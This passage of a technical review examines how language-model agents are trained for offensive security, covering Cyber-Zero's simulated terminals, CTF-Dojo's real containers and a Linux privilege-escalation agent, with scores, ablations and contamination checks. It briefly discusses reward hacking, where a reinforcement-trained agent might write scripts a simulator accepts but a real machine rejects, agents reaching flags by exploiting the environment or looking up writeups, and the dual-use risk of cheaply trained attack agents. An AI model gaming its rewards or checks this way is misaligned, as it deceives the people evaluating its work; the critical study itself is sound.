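AutoPenBench has a looser version of the same problem. Its 11 real vulnerabilities all have published exploits, and the expert walkthroughs may well use some of them. Practising a known weakness on one machine and exploiting it on another is a legitimate skill, but it takes less transfer than a new suite suggests. Rescoring both suites without the tasks that match the walkthroughs would show how much of the gain remains. On Cybench, three shared challenges would be enough to erase the gain.

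## August 2025: Cyber-Zero and simulated terminals

Running a CTF challenge requires its files, its software and often a live server, which organisers tend to switch off after the competition. Players post their writeups on public archives such as CTFtime, where they remain available. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned writeups into complete training trajectories without running any challenges.

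Unlike the walkthroughs used for Pentest-R1, a CTF writeup may give only the main idea and a final script, leaving out the file listings, failed attempts and most of the terminal output. Cyber-Zero uses two language models to invent the missing parts.

### Two models and no machine

Zhuo and colleagues began with 6,188 writeups that had passed their quality filters. One model plays the contestant and writes some reasoning followed by one command. Another plays the terminal and writes what a Linux machine might print in reply. The terminal model is given the writeup and the correct flag, so it can invent files and outputs that lead towards the known solution. The project's code, in Amazon Science's *Cyber-Zero* repository, uses DeepSeek-V3-0324 by default and limits a session to 30 exchanges.

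The terminal model's instructions require it to imitate an Ubuntu system, including its error messages, and to reject faulty scripts. It must keep the flag hard to find and must not give it away. If the contestant gets stuck, the model can add a hint enclosed in markers.

The prompt tells the contestant to pretend that the challenge is unfamiliar, make deliberate mistakes and then correct them, take at least ten steps, and present any hints as its own thoughts. It also tells the contestant to use the writeup as guidance but never mention it, so the contestant may have been able to see the writeup. These instructions are meant to produce a record of trial and error, which a polished writeup lacks.

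Zhuo and colleagues kept a trajectory only if it ended with the writeup's flag, followed the command format and was consistent throughout. This left 9,464 trajectories, about half of the total if they ran three simulations for each writeup. Training on these trajectories is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with DeepSeek-V3-0324 as the teacher and smaller open models as the students.

The difference from ordinary rejection sampling is easiest to see in the probability of a trajectory. In a real attempt, this is the product over all turns t of

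π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

where hₜ is the history so far, aₜ is the agent's command and oₜ is the machine's output. Cyber-Zero replaces P, the behaviour of a real machine, with a language model's guess, which also depends on the writeup and the flag. The filter then selects the trajectories that reach the flag in this invented world. No program runs at any stage, so a matching flag shows that the session agrees with the writeup, not that the commands would have worked.

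### A flag from the wrong numbers

One of the five sample trajectories that Zhuo and colleagues printed shows how far the two can differ. It covers yadlp, a cryptography challenge from DownUnderCTF 2021 that splits a 48-character flag into six pieces, turns each into a number, and combines the numbers in one equation over an unusual number system.

The contestant guesses that this system is really a well-known one and writes a script to compare them. The simulated terminal prints identical results for both. But the challenge's multiplication rule has a term that the contestant's version lacks, so a real machine would have printed different results and exposed the mistake.

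The contestant then solves for each of the six numbers as if the other five were absent, which cannot recover the pieces. The terminal prints six numbers. The first decodes to text beginning with "Y", although the flag begins with "D". Each of the other five is too large to fit in eight characters, and together the six would take up 53 characters. The terminal nevertheless prints the correct 48-character flag, and the contestant submits it. Zhuo and colleagues describe this as a successful solution.

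The hints also left traces. The contestant opens three of its turns with "You're right", and apologizes in one of them, although nothing in the visible terminal output has corrected it. It was presumably answering hints that the researchers later removed. The instructions explicitly forbade such replies, but the filters missed them.

A student could still learn good habits from this session, even though the mathematics is wrong. The contestant reads the source code before writing any of its own, tests its guess, notices that it has recovered only part of the flag, and goes back to fix the script. But the session cannot teach a student to recognise a failed test, because the terminal confirmed a false guess.

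One example is not enough to estimate the error rate across the other 9,463 trajectories. Cryptography is probably among the worst cases, because a language model cannot reliably do arithmetic on 155-digit numbers. It should be better at imitating a directory listing. Running a sample of the solutions on restored challenges would give an estimate. In the repository's documentation, DeepSeek-V3-0324 grades the quality of the trajectories instead, but a grader with the same weaknesses as the simulator is unlikely to catch bad arithmetic.

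*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) objects to selecting trajectories only by whether the agent found the flag, because nobody examines how the agent found it before the trajectory becomes training data. The paper raises this objection even when the commands really ran, as they did in CTF-Dojo, which Zhuo and colleagues released later in August 2025. The objection is stronger for Cyber-Zero, where the terminal model was given the flag in advance.

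### EnIGMA+ and twenty faulty tasks

The tests used real containers, unlike the training data. Zhuo and colleagues ran them in EnIGMA+, their faster version of an existing CTF harness, EnIGMA. EnIGMA+ gives an agent a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a decompiler, and a debugger and server connection that stay open between commands. It also runs many challenges in parallel, which cuts the time to run a few hundred from days to hours.

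The simulated sessions copied this interface, including its commands and the layout of its replies. Some of the gain must therefore come from the students' familiarity with the test format, which was new to the untrained models.

While preparing the three test suites, Zhuo and colleagues found problems with 20 of the 340 tasks, or about 6%. They could repair only three and dropped the other 17.

| Suite | Problem | Tasks | Outcome |
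|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Needs a picoCTF server, several of which have closed | 7 | Dropped |
| InterCode-CTF | Needs the model to read an image | 2 | Dropped |
| NYU CTF Bench | Network configuration missing | 7 | Dropped |
| NYU CTF Bench | Challenge files missing | 1 | Dropped |
| NYU CTF Bench | Server name or set-up file missing | 2 | Repaired |
| Cybench | Wrong server name | 1 | Repaired |

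Earlier work had already identified several of the InterCode-CTF problems. The Cybench fault existed only in a copy that the EnIGMA team had redistributed, and the original task worked. Dropping unsolvable tasks raises every percentage slightly but doesn't favour the trained model over the untrained one. A model that solves 108 tasks scores 33.4% on the remaining 323 and would score 31.8% on the full 340.

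### Gains by model and suite

The main results come from Qwen3 models of three sizes, with one attempt per task. Each cell shows the number of tasks solved before and after training. The last row gives the teacher's score without a writeup.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All tasks (323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38 → 59 | 3 → 12 | 2 → 4 | 43 → 75 |
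| Qwen3-14B | 55 → 67 | 5 → 19 | 5 → 8 | 65 → 94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 → 75 | 9 → 26 | 2 → 7 | 71 → 108 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 75 | 12 | 11 | 98 |

All three models improved on all three suites. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 4.7% (rough 95% interval 2.5% to 8.7%) to 13.5% (9.4% to 19.1%), and the intervals do not overlap. Its improvement on Cybench is less certain. If the model still solved the two tasks it could solve before training, it gained five more and lost none, and five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

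These scores come from single runs in which the model always chose its most likely next word, although the *EnIGMA+* documentation recommends running each model several times. When Zhuo and colleagues sampled the 14-billion-parameter model's answers with some randomness, its Pass@1 on NYU CTF Bench was 7.7%, or about 15 tasks, compared with 19 in the main run. The untrained model scored 2.0% under the same conditions, so the gain was still large.

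The trained 32-billion-parameter model solved ten more tasks than its teacher. Its lead came entirely from NYU CTF Bench, where it solved 26 tasks and the teacher solved 12. The two tied on InterCode-CTF, and the student solved four fewer tasks on Cybench. The student can outperform its teacher because the teacher had human writeups to work from when it generated the training data, and because the teacher was not trained in the harness.

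Zhuo and colleagues also describe the model as matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is a little generous, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 120 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 140. However, the trained model's successful attempts cost $0.59, compared with $22.16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, not counting failed attempts. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that cheap training without live challenges could help attackers as well as defenders.

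The method also worked on the older Qwen2.5-Instruct models, though less evenly. The 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 35 tasks to about 54, the 14-billion model from 48 to 83, and the 32-billion model from 75 to 90. The 32-billion model started four tasks ahead of Qwen3-32B but finished 18 behind it, so training on the same trajectories can evidently help one model much more than another of the same size.

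Training on software engineering did not substitute for training on CTF trajectories. SWE-agent-LM is a family of open models that other researchers had trained to fix bugs in code. Its 7-billion-parameter version solved none of the 323 tasks, and its 32-billion-parameter version did worse than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on every suite. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills do not transfer to security. But they also found that the smaller model failed to follow basic instructions, so its score is weak evidence of its skill in either field.

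### Two figures for the largest gain

Published figures for Cyber-Zero's largest gain differ. The preprint's current text, dated 16 November 2026, gives 11.4 percentage points. The 2025 abstract of *Cyber-Zero* and its abstract for the ICLR conference (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both give 13.1.

The 11.4-point gain is Qwen3-32B's improvement across all 323 tasks, from 22.0% to 33.4%. If the final score in the earlier version was also 33.4%, the 13.1-point gain implies a baseline of 20.3%. No whole number of tasks gives 20.3%, since 65 of 323 is 20.1% and 66 is 20.4%.

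A data-entry error would explain the discrepancy. The untrained model solved 60 of the 91 InterCode-CTF tasks, or 65.9%. Entering that result as 60% reduces its total from 71 tasks to the equivalent of 65.6 out of 323, or 20.3%. The change between versions was therefore most likely a correction to the baseline, with the trained model's score unchanged. The 11.4 figure is the one that fits the task counts.

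### What the models learned from invented output

Much of the improvement seems to come from persistence and orderly work. Zhuo and colleagues counted an agent as stuck in a loop if it repeated the same command three times in a row. The rates below cover attempts that ended within both the 40-step limit and the model's memory limit.

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
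| Qwen3-8B | 36.0% → 11.1% | 44.0% → 21.1% | 51.6% → 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.1% → 7.8% | 27.0% → 15.4% | 27.8% → 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.7% → 1.1% | 22.9% → 15.4% | 22.0% → 8.8% |

Applied to the full suites, the drop in looping means that the 8-billion-parameter model made roughly 78 fewer looping attempts. It solved 32 more tasks, so escaping loops could explain its whole improvement. The 32-billion-parameter model made only about 25 fewer looping attempts but solved 37 more tasks. Even if all 25 of those attempts had ended in a flag, about a third of the gain would need another explanation, such as better choice of tools or more knowledge of common weaknesses.

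An ablation removed the conversation between the two models. In this "single-turn" version, a model wrote each trajectory in a single pass instead of exchanging messages with a simulated terminal. The trajectories still imitated the harness.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B, tasks solved (323) | Qwen3-14B, tasks solved (323) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 65 |
| Single-turn trajectories | 23 | 38 |
| Conversations between two models | 75 | 94 |

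Training on single-turn trajectories made both models much worse than no training. The 8-billion-parameter model no longer captured any of the flags it had captured before on NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, and it got stuck in loops in more than 70% of its attempts on each suite. These trajectories were shorter and contained few errors, so the model saw few examples of recovery. Neither version of the data involved a running program, so the gap shows that the form of a trajectory can matter a great deal even when all its output is invented. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of using two models to generate the data from the effect of longer sessions with more mistakes.

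Training on a wider range of challenges also helped. With simulations of 10% of the available challenges, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 53 InterCode-CTF tasks, two fewer than before training. With simulations of all of them, it solved 67. On NYU CTF Bench, it solved 11 tasks after training on one simulated session per writeup and 19 after training on three. The additional sessions may have helped because simulations of the same writeup can contain different mistakes and recoveries, or because they gave the model more examples to train on.

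Adding variety improved results less on Cybench than on InterCode-CTF. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that unverified simulations may fail to capture the more sophisticated reasoning that professional challenges require. The yadlp example fits this explanation. Many easy challenges require running a familiar tool and reading its output carefully, and a language model can imitate that output well. Hard challenges often depend on a detail that the solver discovers only when a program behaves unexpectedly. A simulator given the intended answer may leave out that unexpected behavior.

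Repeated sampling offers some evidence that training did more than make the models more consistent. On NYU CTF Bench, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% of tasks in one attempt and 9.6% in two, while the untrained model solved only 3.0% in two. The trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to five. However, the untrained model might have solved the extra tasks if given more than five attempts, especially since it would have wasted many of its attempts stuck in loops.

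*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) extends simulated environments from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. For hacking tasks, this would make the simulator's errors more harmful. A model trained by imitation copies the false successes in its data, but one trained by reward could learn to produce more of them, for example by writing plausible scripts that the simulator accepts and a real machine would reject.

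### How much the exclusion of tested competitions guards against leakage

Zhuo and colleagues excluded writeups from the competitions that supplied tasks for the three test suites. This prevents the most direct form of leakage, in which a student model trains on the solution to a test task. The exclusion is a clear improvement on Pentest-R1, whose training walkthroughs may have overlapped with Cybench.

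Related challenges can still get through. One of the published training examples comes from Cyber Apocalypse 2025, and some Cybench tasks come from the 2024 edition. Organisers often keep their style, favourite tools and some of their challenge writers from year to year. Removing every edition by the same organisers would make the test stricter.

The exclusion also cannot remove what the models learned in earlier training. NYU CTF Bench draws on competitions held from 2017 onwards, and writeups of its challenges had been public for years when the Qwen3 models appeared in 2025. Comparing scores before and after the new training removes part of the problem, because the original models had the same knowledge. But a model that stops looping and works through a challenge properly has more opportunities to use a partly memorized solution, and the resulting gain would look like new skill.

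EnIGMA+ leaves its strict network restrictions off by default, and the instructions in the published training examples tell the agent that its container is connected to the internet and that it may use any online resource. If the tests used the same settings, an agent could also have looked up a writeup of the task it was attempting. Searching the test trajectories would show whether any agent did this, and testing on challenges written after the models' training data was collected would also address memorised solutions.

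## August 2025: CTF-Dojo and challenges that run

Later in August 2025, several of Cyber-Zero's researchers released CTF-Dojo, a set of 658 challenges that run in real containers. The teacher's script has to work on an actual machine, and a session counts as a success only if the agent recovers the flag. Zhuo and colleagues used the successful sessions to train Qwen3 models of the same three sizes as in Cyber-Zero and tested them on the same three suites. The two projects provide the closest available comparison between executed and simulated training data.

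### Rebuilding an archive automatically

The challenges come from an archive that a team at Arizona State University maintains on its teaching platform, pwn.college. Gupta, Gabani and colleagues (2025), in *CTF Archive*, describe more than 650 challenges from over a decade of competitions, all playable in a browser. Organisers often publish the source files for their challenges after a competition, but the files may lack a core system library, depend on a particular kernel or come without set-up instructions.

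The archive suits a student working on one challenge at a time, but collecting training data takes thousands of attempts, in containers that a program can start, reset and connect to an agent harness. Zhuo and colleagues therefore built CTF-Forge, a pipeline in which a language model writes three configuration files for each challenge. The first specifies how to build the container, the second gives it an address on a private network, and the third holds the task description, the list of files for the agent and the flag. The model works from the archive's files and set-up notes, plus an automatic analysis of the challenge's programs. The process takes minutes per challenge.

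The prompts for CTF-Forge contain many rules about common failures. Some binary exploitation programs exit silently when run directly because they expect a network connection. The model must not conclude that these programs are broken. Programs must also send their output immediately, or an agent could wait for a reply that the program has written but not yet sent. The flag's hash and the program that checks it must stay out of the container.

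### Checks on the containers

Zhuo and colleagues checked three times that each container could be built and that its service responded. Of the 658 challenges, 650 passed all three checks, and the researchers also inspected a sample by hand. A service that responds may still be impossible to exploit, for example because a library has the wrong version. Cybench includes a working solution for every task, which guards against this problem. CTF-Dojo has matching writeups for only 150 challenges, and 384 challenges went unsolved by either teacher, so some of those 384 may be broken rather than hard.

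The teachers' attempts exposed another kind of fault on four challenges, where the agent kept submitting the same flag and the checker kept rejecting it. One was a cryptography puzzle from 2014, for which the archive had stored the wrong flag. The agent factored 2449 into 31 × 79, worked out the private key and decrypted the message correctly, and Zhuo and colleagues found a Chinese blog post that confirmed its answer.

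If a challenge's stored flag is wrong, rejection sampling only loses some good examples. Online training with a flag-only reward would get no signal from that challenge. A penalty for wrong flags, like the one in Pentest-R1, would do more harm because it would teach the model to avoid a correct solution.

### From 658 challenges to 486 trajectories

The two teachers were DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, both open models. Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on training with their output. In up to 12 rollouts per challenge, the teachers solved 274 challenges and produced 1,006 successful trajectories. If every challenge received all 12 rollouts, the teachers made about 7,900 attempts and succeeded in 13% of them.

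The researchers then removed duplicates, dropped trajectories longer than 32,768 tokens and kept at most two per challenge, which left 486 trajectories. If all 274 solved challenges are represented, 212 have two trajectories and 62 have one.

The limit of two changes what the training favours. Without it, a challenge that the teachers solved twelve times would count twelve times as much as one they solved once. For a model learning from its own successes, the effect can be written exactly. If p is the success rate on a task and π(τ) the probability of a trajectory, then

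∇ log p = ∇p / p = the average of ∇ log π(τ) over successful attempts

Keeping every success weights each task by its success rate p, so the first training step raises the average success rate. Weighting all solved tasks equally instead raises the average of log p, where an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. Keeping at most two successes per task comes close to equal weighting. This relationship does not strictly hold when a teacher supplies the data, but the limit still shifts weight towards harder tasks.

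It cannot add tasks that the teachers never solved, and those tasks were very unevenly distributed. The category sizes below are approximate because they come from the published solve rates.

| Category | Challenges | Solved by at least one teacher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 228 | 141 | 62% |
| Binary exploitation | 163 | 20 | 12% |
| Reverse engineering | 123 | 52 | 42% |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 36 | 42% |
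| Forensics | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Web | 21 | 8 | 38% |

Binary exploitation makes up a quarter of the collection but accounts for at most 40 of the 486 training examples. Most successful trajectories were short, at 5 to 15 turns, so the student models trained on relatively few long attacks.

The method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and Zhuo and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a natural next step.

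### Writeups as hints

To get more successes, the researchers put a redacted writeup in the teacher's prompt when one was available. They tested the effect on six models, including two Claude models they did not use as teachers. The counts below are out of 658 and come from rounded percentages.

| Model | Solved without hints | Solved with hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 238 | 305 | 67 |
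| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 217 | 261 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 200 | 223 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 157 | 214 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 113 | 160 | 47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85 | 139 | 54 |
| Average | 168 | 217 | 49 |

Only 150 challenges had a writeup, so the average gain of 49 equals about a third of the challenges where a hint was possible. Some of the gain could be ordinary variation between runs. Of the two models used as teachers, Qwen3-Coder gained more than twice as many challenges as DeepSeek-V3-0324.

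Hints can make a trajectory a worse training example. A teacher model that was given a writeup of the solution may go straight to the right weakness without first finding evidence for it. The student model trains on the same steps without the writeup, so it may learn to guess. Two of the researchers therefore checked that the teacher's reasoning did not repeat or paraphrase the hint.

This check partly addresses the objection in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* that nobody examines how agents reach the flag. But an agent that doesn't copy the writeup can still get the flag by exploiting the environment, which the check was not designed to detect.

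### Changing the environment between attempts

CTF-Forge can also vary a challenge each time an agent attempts it. It changes port numbers and file paths, adds irrelevant code, alters details such as timestamps and installed packages, and regenerates any dynamic flag. The vulnerability stays the same, so the variants require only the nearest kind of transfer, to new instances of a familiar problem.

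With four attempts per challenge, variation raised the number of challenges Qwen3-Coder solved from 169 to 211 and the number DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved from 156 to 217. The advantage grew with the number of attempts.

Zhuo and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that variation keeps the agent from overfitting to details of the environment. This could matter for a student trained on the data, but it cannot explain why the teachers solved more, because their parameters did not change between attempts. The second is that some containers were misconfigured, and a fresh configuration sometimes happened to work. This fits the results much better, because varying the configuration gives each attempt a new chance to avoid a fault that would make a fixed container fail every time.

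If that is the main reason, dozens of the fixed containers had faults that the service checks missed. Some of the gain may also come from the teachers trying different approaches when the files looked different. Running known solutions in the fixed containers would distinguish between these two explanations.

The published comparisons for both hints and variation count the challenges solved by the models collecting the data. They show that these aids increase the number of successful trajectories, but not that students learn more from each one, because they do not compare students trained with and without the aids.

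### Two teachers and more data

The two teachers had 181 solved challenges in common. Qwen3-Coder alone solved another 44, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 alone solved another 49. Zhuo and colleagues trained students on each teacher's trajectories separately and on the combined set. The table gives the number of test tasks solved out of 323.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
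| None | 43 | 65 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Coder's trajectories | 56 | 77 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324's trajectories | 57 | 80 | 101 |
| Both | 61 | 83 | 103 |

The combined set did best at every size, but it beat DeepSeek's trajectories alone by only two to four tasks. It also covers more challenges, so the small advantage may come from the extra data rather than from teachers that behave differently. A fair test of diversity would keep the number of trajectories and challenges the same.

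The 32-billion-parameter student did better than either teacher. On the same tests, without writeups, the teachers DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder solved 98 and 79 tasks. Even the student trained only on Qwen3-Coder's trajectories solved 16 more tasks than Qwen3-Coder. The likely reasons are the same as for Cyber-Zero's student.

Zhuo and colleagues also trained on smaller portions of the data and found that the largest model's score rose almost linearly, from 71 tasks with no training to 103 with all 486 trajectories, or about one extra task for every 15 trajectories. The gains had not levelled off by 486 trajectories, but they must eventually, because at that rate training on 9,464 trajectories would bring the score to nearly 700 on a test of 323 tasks.

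### Executed and simulated trajectories compared

Each cell below gives the number of tasks solved after training on CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories, then after training on Cyber-Zero's 9,464.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All tasks (323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49 / 59 | 8 / 12 | 4 / 4 | 61 / 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65 / 67 | 11 / 19 | 7 / 8 | 83 / 94 |
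| Qwen3-32B | 76 / 75 | 20 / 26 | 7 / 7 | 103 / 108 |

Training on CTF-Dojo helped the 32-billion-parameter model solve 32 more tasks, compared with 37 more for Cyber-Zero, while using about 5% as many trajectories. CTF-Dojo achieved 86% of Cyber-Zero's gain at that size, 62% at 14 billion parameters and 56% at 8 billion. This is good evidence that a few hundred executed trajectories can improve a student model substantially, especially a larger one.

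Cyber-Zero solved more tasks in total than CTF-Dojo at every model size, so the results don't show that executed trajectories produce a better final model. The five-task gap at 32 billion parameters could easily be chance, but the 14-task gap at 8 billion is harder to dismiss. CTF-Dojo's abstract calls its 32-billion-parameter model a new state of the art among open-weight models, although Cyber-Zero's model scores higher in the same paper's results table.

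Dividing the gains by the number of trajectories would exaggerate CTF-Dojo's efficiency, because early training examples often help most. Cyber-Zero's first 486 trajectories might also have produced much of its improvement. The best evidence against that possibility is Cyber-Zero's ablation, in which simulations of 10% of the challenges did not improve Qwen3-14B's InterCode-CTF score. CTF-Dojo's data raised that score by ten tasks. This comparison favours executed trajectories when data are scarce, but it covers only one model and one suite.

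Several other differences could affect the comparison:

- **Choice of challenges.** CTF-Dojo's data cover only challenges that a teacher could solve on a real machine. Cyber-Zero could include much harder ones, because its simulated terminal knew the flag.
- **Teachers.** Cyber-Zero used only DeepSeek-V3-0324. Restricting CTF-Dojo to the same teacher lowers its largest model's total from 103 to 101, so this probably matters little.
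- **Testing method.** Cyber-Zero's main scores come from single runs without random sampling, while Zhuo and colleagues describe sampling three attempts per task for CTF-Dojo. Using Cyber-Zero's sampled score for the 14-billion-parameter model would halve its lead on NYU CTF Bench, from eight tasks to about four.

The number of training examples is also a poor measure of the work needed to collect them. CTF-Dojo needed roughly 7,900 attempts to get 486 usable trajectories. If Cyber-Zero ran three simulations per writeup, it needed about 18,600, a little over twice as many attempts for nineteen times as many finished trajectories. CTF-Dojo's attempts also required working containers.

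Neither project isolated the value of execution. Researchers could do so by running half the sessions on real machines and half in a simulated terminal, while keeping the challenges, teacher and number of trajectories the same.

### Test tasks in the training collection

Cyber-Zero excluded whole competitions that had supplied test tasks. The CTF-Dojo researchers instead removed individual tasks that overlapped with the test set, and reported finding three. Their published list still appears to contain eleven tasks from NYU CTF Bench, of which nine are from the 2017 CSAW competition and two from the 2021 qualifying round. Seven of the names, including "bananascript" and "grumpcheck", exactly match names in the full task list by Shao and colleagues. The other four differ only in capitals, spaces or underscores.

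This could matter a good deal, because the 32-billion-parameter model gained exactly eleven tasks on NYU CTF Bench, going from 9 to 20. However, only challenges that a teacher solved could enter the training data, which would be about four of the eleven at the teachers' average success rate in each category.

The list marks six of them as solved by both teachers, but the marks are not believable. In reverse engineering, the first 6 solved challenges are credited to Qwen3-Coder alone, the next 9 to DeepSeek-V3-0324 alone and the next 37 to both, and every later challenge is marked unsolved. Solved challenges in the other categories are credited in the same order. Because the list orders the competitions alphabetically, real results would not be grouped this way. A script may have generated the marks from the category totals, which do match.

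The training trajectories would show which test tasks the students had seen. Until someone removes the shared tasks and recalculates the scores, CTF-Dojo's gain on NYU CTF Bench deserves less confidence than Cyber-Zero's. The overlap also slightly weakens the case for data efficiency, since a few leaked solutions make up a larger share of 486 examples than of 9,464.

### Two figures for CTF-Dojo's gain

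Zhuo and colleagues gave CTF-Dojo's largest gain as 11.6 percentage points in their NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026 abstracts. The preprint's abstract of 16 November 2026 gives 9.9, although its results table and conclusion still have 11.6.

The trained model scores 31.9% in each case, and only the baseline differs. The higher gain uses a baseline of 20.3%, the same figure that explains the discrepancy in Cyber-Zero's results. Another entry in CTF-Dojo's table supports the explanation that someone entered task counts as percentages. Qwen3-14B solved 55 of 91 InterCode-CTF tasks before training, or 60.4%, but the table lists 55.0%.

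Correcting the baselines raises the 8-billion-parameter model's total gain from the 4.7 points given in the table to 5.6. It lowers the 14-billion model's gain from 7.1 to 5.6 and the 32-billion model's from 11.6 to 9.9.

### Online training in these containers

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an online reinforcement learning run in CTF-Dojo's containers. Such a run seems feasible on part of the collection. Without training or hints, Qwen3-32B solved about 113 of the challenges and Qwen3-14B about 85, so either model would earn some rewards from the start. It would probably learn little from most of the rest, including nearly all the binary exploitation challenges.

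The closest follow-up is *unix-ctf* (2026), which uses online reinforcement learning in containers it generates. Each container holds eight hidden flags instead of one, so fewer groups of attempts are wasted because they all earn the same reward.

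## 2026: generated hosts and a controlled test of transfer

In both Pentest-R1 and CTF-Dojo, some test tasks may have overlapped with the training material, which came from other people's archives. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues at TU Wien (2026) avoided this problem by generating their own training machines, so they could decide exactly which weaknesses the model would practise. Their model, PrivEsc-LLM, has 4 billion parameters, half as many as the models in the 2025 reinforcement learning experiments. They first posted the study in March 2026 and later revised it, replacing the earlier figures.

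The task is Linux privilege escalation, which attackers often attempt after breaking in. The agent starts with an ordinary user account and tries to gain the rights of root, the account with full control of the system. It doesn't have to find a target or move across a network, so the task covers only one step of a full attack.

### Twelve machines with one weakness each

The test benchmark comes from *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It consists of 12 virtual machines, each secure except for one planted weakness. Some have a root password that is weak, reused or left in a readable file. Others give a program or an account more rights than it needs, or run a scheduled job that an ordinary user can tamper with. On one machine, the user can access the software that runs containers.

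A professional tester with seven years of experience, given about five minutes per machine, gained root on 9 of the 12. With hints for the other three, the tester reached 11. Two automatic tools gained root on 2 machines and 1 machine, respectively. GPT-4-Turbo solved between 33% and 83%, depending on how much guidance and memory it had, while Llama 3 never exceeded 33%.

Testers have reason to want a small model that runs on their own hardware, because sending a client's passwords and files to an outside company may be unacceptable. But small models have done badly at this task. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) cite success rates of 8% to 16% in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*. They tried five aids that require no training, such as retrieving reference material and having the model reflect on its results. Reflection helped most. The models had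 more trouble finding the weakness than exploiting it.

### Ten generators and a secret file

Normann and colleagues wrote ten generators, each defining one vulnerability family. A generator produces hosts with the same kind of weakness but randomly chosen details, much as Random-Crypto does for ciphers. Four families involve passwords, three involve programs with excessive rights, two involve scheduled jobs and one involves a reused login key.

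The flag is a secret file on the host that only root can read. An agent that becomes root inside some other container still can't read it, so success depends on gaining root on the right machine.

The researchers trained the model on one set of hosts, chose between versions of it on a second set, and tested it on 12 other machines. They removed the test machines' passwords, file names, program names and job names from the generators, so the model could not succeed by memorising a value from training. They chose the reward, the prompt and the final checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) without looking at test results.

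The kinds of weakness, however, overlap between training and testing. Ten of the 12 test machines have a weakness from a family that the model practised. An eleventh gives the ordinary account unrestricted administrator rights. No generator does this, though one grants such rights for a single program. Only the twelfth, the machine with access to the container software, belongs to a family that the researchers withheld completely. The benchmark therefore mostly measures transfer to new instances of familiar problems.

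### A supervised warm start

Normann and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning so that reinforcement learning would have some successes to work with. The student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model that succeeded in 119 of 120 attempts on the test machines. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

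An ablation compared six kinds of teacher trajectory. "Guided" teachers received the solution in advance, while "unguided" teachers saw only what the student would see. Both types produced trajectories with no reasoning, a short summary of the reasoning or the full reasoning text. Each version of the student trained on 2,000 trajectories and then made 500 attempts on the hosts set aside for selection. The table gives each version's success rate within 20 rounds. A round is one response from the model, which may contain several commands.

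| Reasoning in the trajectories | Guided teacher | Unguided teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

Unguided trajectories with full reasoning gave the best result by eight percentage points. Normann and colleagues explain that a teacher without the solution has to explore, make mistakes and recover, and that it reasons only from evidence the student will also have.

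CTF-Dojo did not make this comparison. It gave hints to teachers but did not measure how the hints affected the students. However, CTF-Dojo's teachers failed most of their attempts, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rarely needed help with privilege escalation, so hints could do little except change the style of its trajectories. For hard challenges, training on a guided trajectory may still be better than having no trajectory.

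The ablation also changed the teacher's reasoning mode, which was on for the unguided teacher and off for the guided one. Guided trajectories with full reasoning averaged 3,525 tokens, compared with 8,751 for the unguided ones. With short reasoning, the guided version did slightly better. Some of the eight-point advantage may therefore come from longer and better reasoning. Testing a guided teacher with reasoning on would show how much.

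### Rewards for success and for speed

In the second stage, the model practised on newly generated hosts, making eight attempts at each of ten hosts per training step. Normann and colleagues compared rewards built from three parts. The outcome reward depends only on whether the agent gained root:

R_outcome = 1 for verified root, 0 otherwise

The round bonus pays more for success in fewer rounds. In simplified form, for an attempt that takes h rounds out of a maximum of 20, it is

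R_round = R_outcome × (1 − h/20)

The cost bonus counts the time C that the model and its commands take, in seconds:

R_cost = R_outcome × (1 − C/540), with a minimum of 0

Limits on the time counted for each response and each command keep one slow call from dominating the total. The four rewards in the ablation were

- R_outcome
- R_outcome + R_round
- R_outcome + 0.1 × R_cost
- R_outcome + R_round + 0.1 × R_cost

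All four also deducted 0.05 from any attempt in which the model issued a malformed tool call. Neither bonus applies to a failed attempt, so the model cannot get them for harmless activity, as it could with the rewards for valid commands in Pentest-R1.

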